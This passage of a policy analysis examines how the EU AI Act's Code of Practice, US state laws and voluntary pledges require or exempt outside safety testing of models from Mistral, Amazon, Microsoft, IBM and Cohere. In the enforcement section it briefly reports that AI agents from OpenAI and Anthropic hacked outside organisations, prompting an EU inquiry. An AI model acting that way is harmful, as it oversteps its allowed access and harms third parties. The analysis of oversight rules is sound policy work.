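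Amazon's past arrangements would meet only part of this rule, which calls for outsiders to conduct evaluations. Nemesys did this for CBRN weapons, but METR reviewed Amazon's own results, and that probably wouldn't be enough.

A developer can go ahead without outside evaluators if it looks for qualified ones early and can't find any. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exemption could matter more for Mistral or Amazon than for OpenAI, because testers with few staff already prioritize the leading models and could turn down a mid-tier developer's request.

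### The exemption for similar models

Developers also don't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The new model must meet three conditions:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
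- It has no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The FAR.AI talk *The EU Code of Practice* illustrates the purpose with three Anthropic models of different sizes, released together. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives Sonnet similar protections, it shouldn't have to repeat all the work for Sonnet.

Mistral would find it much harder to use this exemption with GPT-5 as its reference model. A developer must know its reference model well enough to carry out a full risk assessment of it, which for another company's model includes having the parameters. OpenAI doesn't give Mistral that information. Even another company's open-weight model might not qualify, because its developer may have kept other necessary details private.

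The Code's security rules don't require developers to protect a model's weights from theft if anyone can download a more capable model. The drafters therefore accepted that theft of a model matters less when a stronger one is public, but they didn't apply that reasoning to testing.

A developer can more easily use one of its own older models as the reference. Any model on the market before the Code came out on July 10, 2025 qualifies, even if nobody has fully assessed it, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model could therefore be exempt from outside testing because it is similar in ability to an old model that had no outside tests either.

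Amazon's results show how the comparison might work. If Nova 2 Lite had needed an exemption, Amazon could have proposed Nova Premier as the reference model, because it was on sale before July 2025. The two models' biology scores were almost equal, but Nova 2 Lite did better in chemistry and on Cybench. The radiological finding would have been a further reason to refuse the exemption for CBRN risks. Mistral would also struggle to claim the exemption for Large 4's cyberattack risks, because it has advertised the model's ability to reproduce software vulnerabilities.

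### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, run its own tests, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with the formal powers available if those aren't enough.

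The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how much access developers give outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not say which companies had received the requests. Mistral was among five developers that did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

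The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it followed the hacking of outside organisations by the companies' AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Virkkunen's statement that the AI Office's requests covered external evaluation, security and monitoring. The Commission does not appear to have named any of the five developers as the subject of a safety inquiry, but that doesn't show that it has ignored them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

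The office has limited capacity to test models itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says the office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a new scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. METR and SecureBio have contracts to help with some of the methods. The office does not appear to have announced a test of a model from any of the five developers, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic give it an obvious reason to start with those companies.

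### Revenue and computing tests in American states

The full duties of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they use outside assessors. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far outsiders took part in the risk assessment. The law doesn't require them to hire outside assessors, so a company could apparently comply by disclosing that it had used none.

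New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern and take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require large developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go further by requiring independent audits every year from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state. These audits may not include dangerous capability tests, because an auditor could check that a company had followed its own framework without running any tasks on the model.

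Amazon, Microsoft and IBM easily meet the revenue condition because it counts all of a company's revenue, including sales from cloud computing, software and, in Amazon's case, shopping. Mistral and Cohere are much smaller and probably fell short in 2025. Meeting the condition has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. IBM would meet it even if Mistral Large 4 were better at cyberattacks than any IBM model. If Mistral's revenue passes $500 million in 2026, the company will meet the condition in 2027.

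A threshold based only on computing can have the opposite effect. The EU's could cover Mistral, a fairly young company, and miss IBM, a very large one that trains small models. The American threshold, 10^26 operations, is ten times higher and may miss all five developers. Even with the Blackwell chips, the estimate for Mistral Large 4 is only a fifth of that. MAI-Base-2 would need 208 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold in pretraining alone, about six times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Later training could raise Microsoft's total considerably, so Microsoft is the most likely of the five to meet both conditions.

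The amount of computing used to train a model also becomes a poorer guide to its ability as training methods improve. If Microsoft's private comparison of MAI-Base-2 with an OpenAI model is right, a legal threshold based on computing could cover OpenAI's model and leave out a better one from Microsoft. Companies can avoid the full duties of the state laws even more easily than they could under a single condition, because those duties apply only to companies that meet both conditions.

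### Voluntary agreements

All five developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including tests by independent bodies and their home governments. The commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer could argue that they don't apply to its less advanced models. No authority enforces the commitments, and little happens when a company doesn't follow through. In July 2026, more than two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish the framework it had promised.

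Of the five, only Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Such agreements are voluntary, but the government can put pressure on developers in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. A model that trails the leaders is less likely to attract such pressure.

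Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026 promised outside scrutiny. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mistral, Cohere, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM are not on that list, even though Amazon and Microsoft sell some of the leading companies' models. Nvidia is on the list although its own models also trail the leaders', so trailing can't explain why Amazon and Microsoft are missing.

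Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other companies. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. France and Canada, the home countries of Mistral and Cohere, were among the six governments that signed. It is unclear whether Mistral or Cohere signed.

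### Coverage by law and agreement

The entries for computing thresholds rely on the estimates above, since none of the five has published a total for its current flagship.

| Law or agreement | Trigger | Outside testing | Which of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Optional | Probably Microsoft and Amazon, possibly Mistral |
| EU Code of Practice | A signature and a model with systemic risk | Required, with exemptions | All five signed, but the rule covers only the models caught by the Act |
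| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Disclosure only | Possibly Microsoft |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | Not required | Possibly Microsoft |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | As in California | Independent audits from 2028 | Possibly Microsoft |
| Seoul commitments | A signature and a frontier model | "As appropriate" | All five signed |
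| CAISI agreements | A signed agreement | Government testing | Microsoft |
| White House accord | A company's own commitment | Outside auditors | None |
| Paris Call | A signature | "Where appropriate" | Microsoft, others unclear |

### Private reports and public scores

Even where these rules lead to a test, most of the results would go to a government. Under the EU's Code, a developer sends the AI Office a report with all the relevant test results, a description of how it elicited the model's abilities, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from its outside evaluators. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can remove commercially sensitive details, and it doesn't have to publish anything about a model that qualifies as similarly safe. Mistral could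 therefore have given the AI Office a full report on Large 4 without the public knowing.

The AI Office might still find those reports hard to compare. Each developer chooses its own evaluators, who may use different tasks and different software around the model. The audits in Illinois could also be hard to compare if auditors judge each company against its own framework, because the frameworks set different thresholds.

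CAISI has published detailed findings on Chinese models, so it could in principle do the same for Microsoft's models. But its agreement with Microsoft concerns national security, and there is no public sign that it plans to release the results.

The Code's rules for the period after release are more likely to produce comparable public scores. A developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as they follow rules on security and responsible disclosure, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. SecureBio could use this access to run the Virology Capabilities Test in the same way on models from Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, then publish the scores beside those of Claude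 and GPT.

Similarly safe models are exempt from this rule too, and it doesn't require any tester to apply. The weights of Ergo and Mistral Large 4 are already public, so testers could have started measuring the public versions when the weights came out. For these two models, the main benefit of the rule would be access to a version with fewer safeguards.
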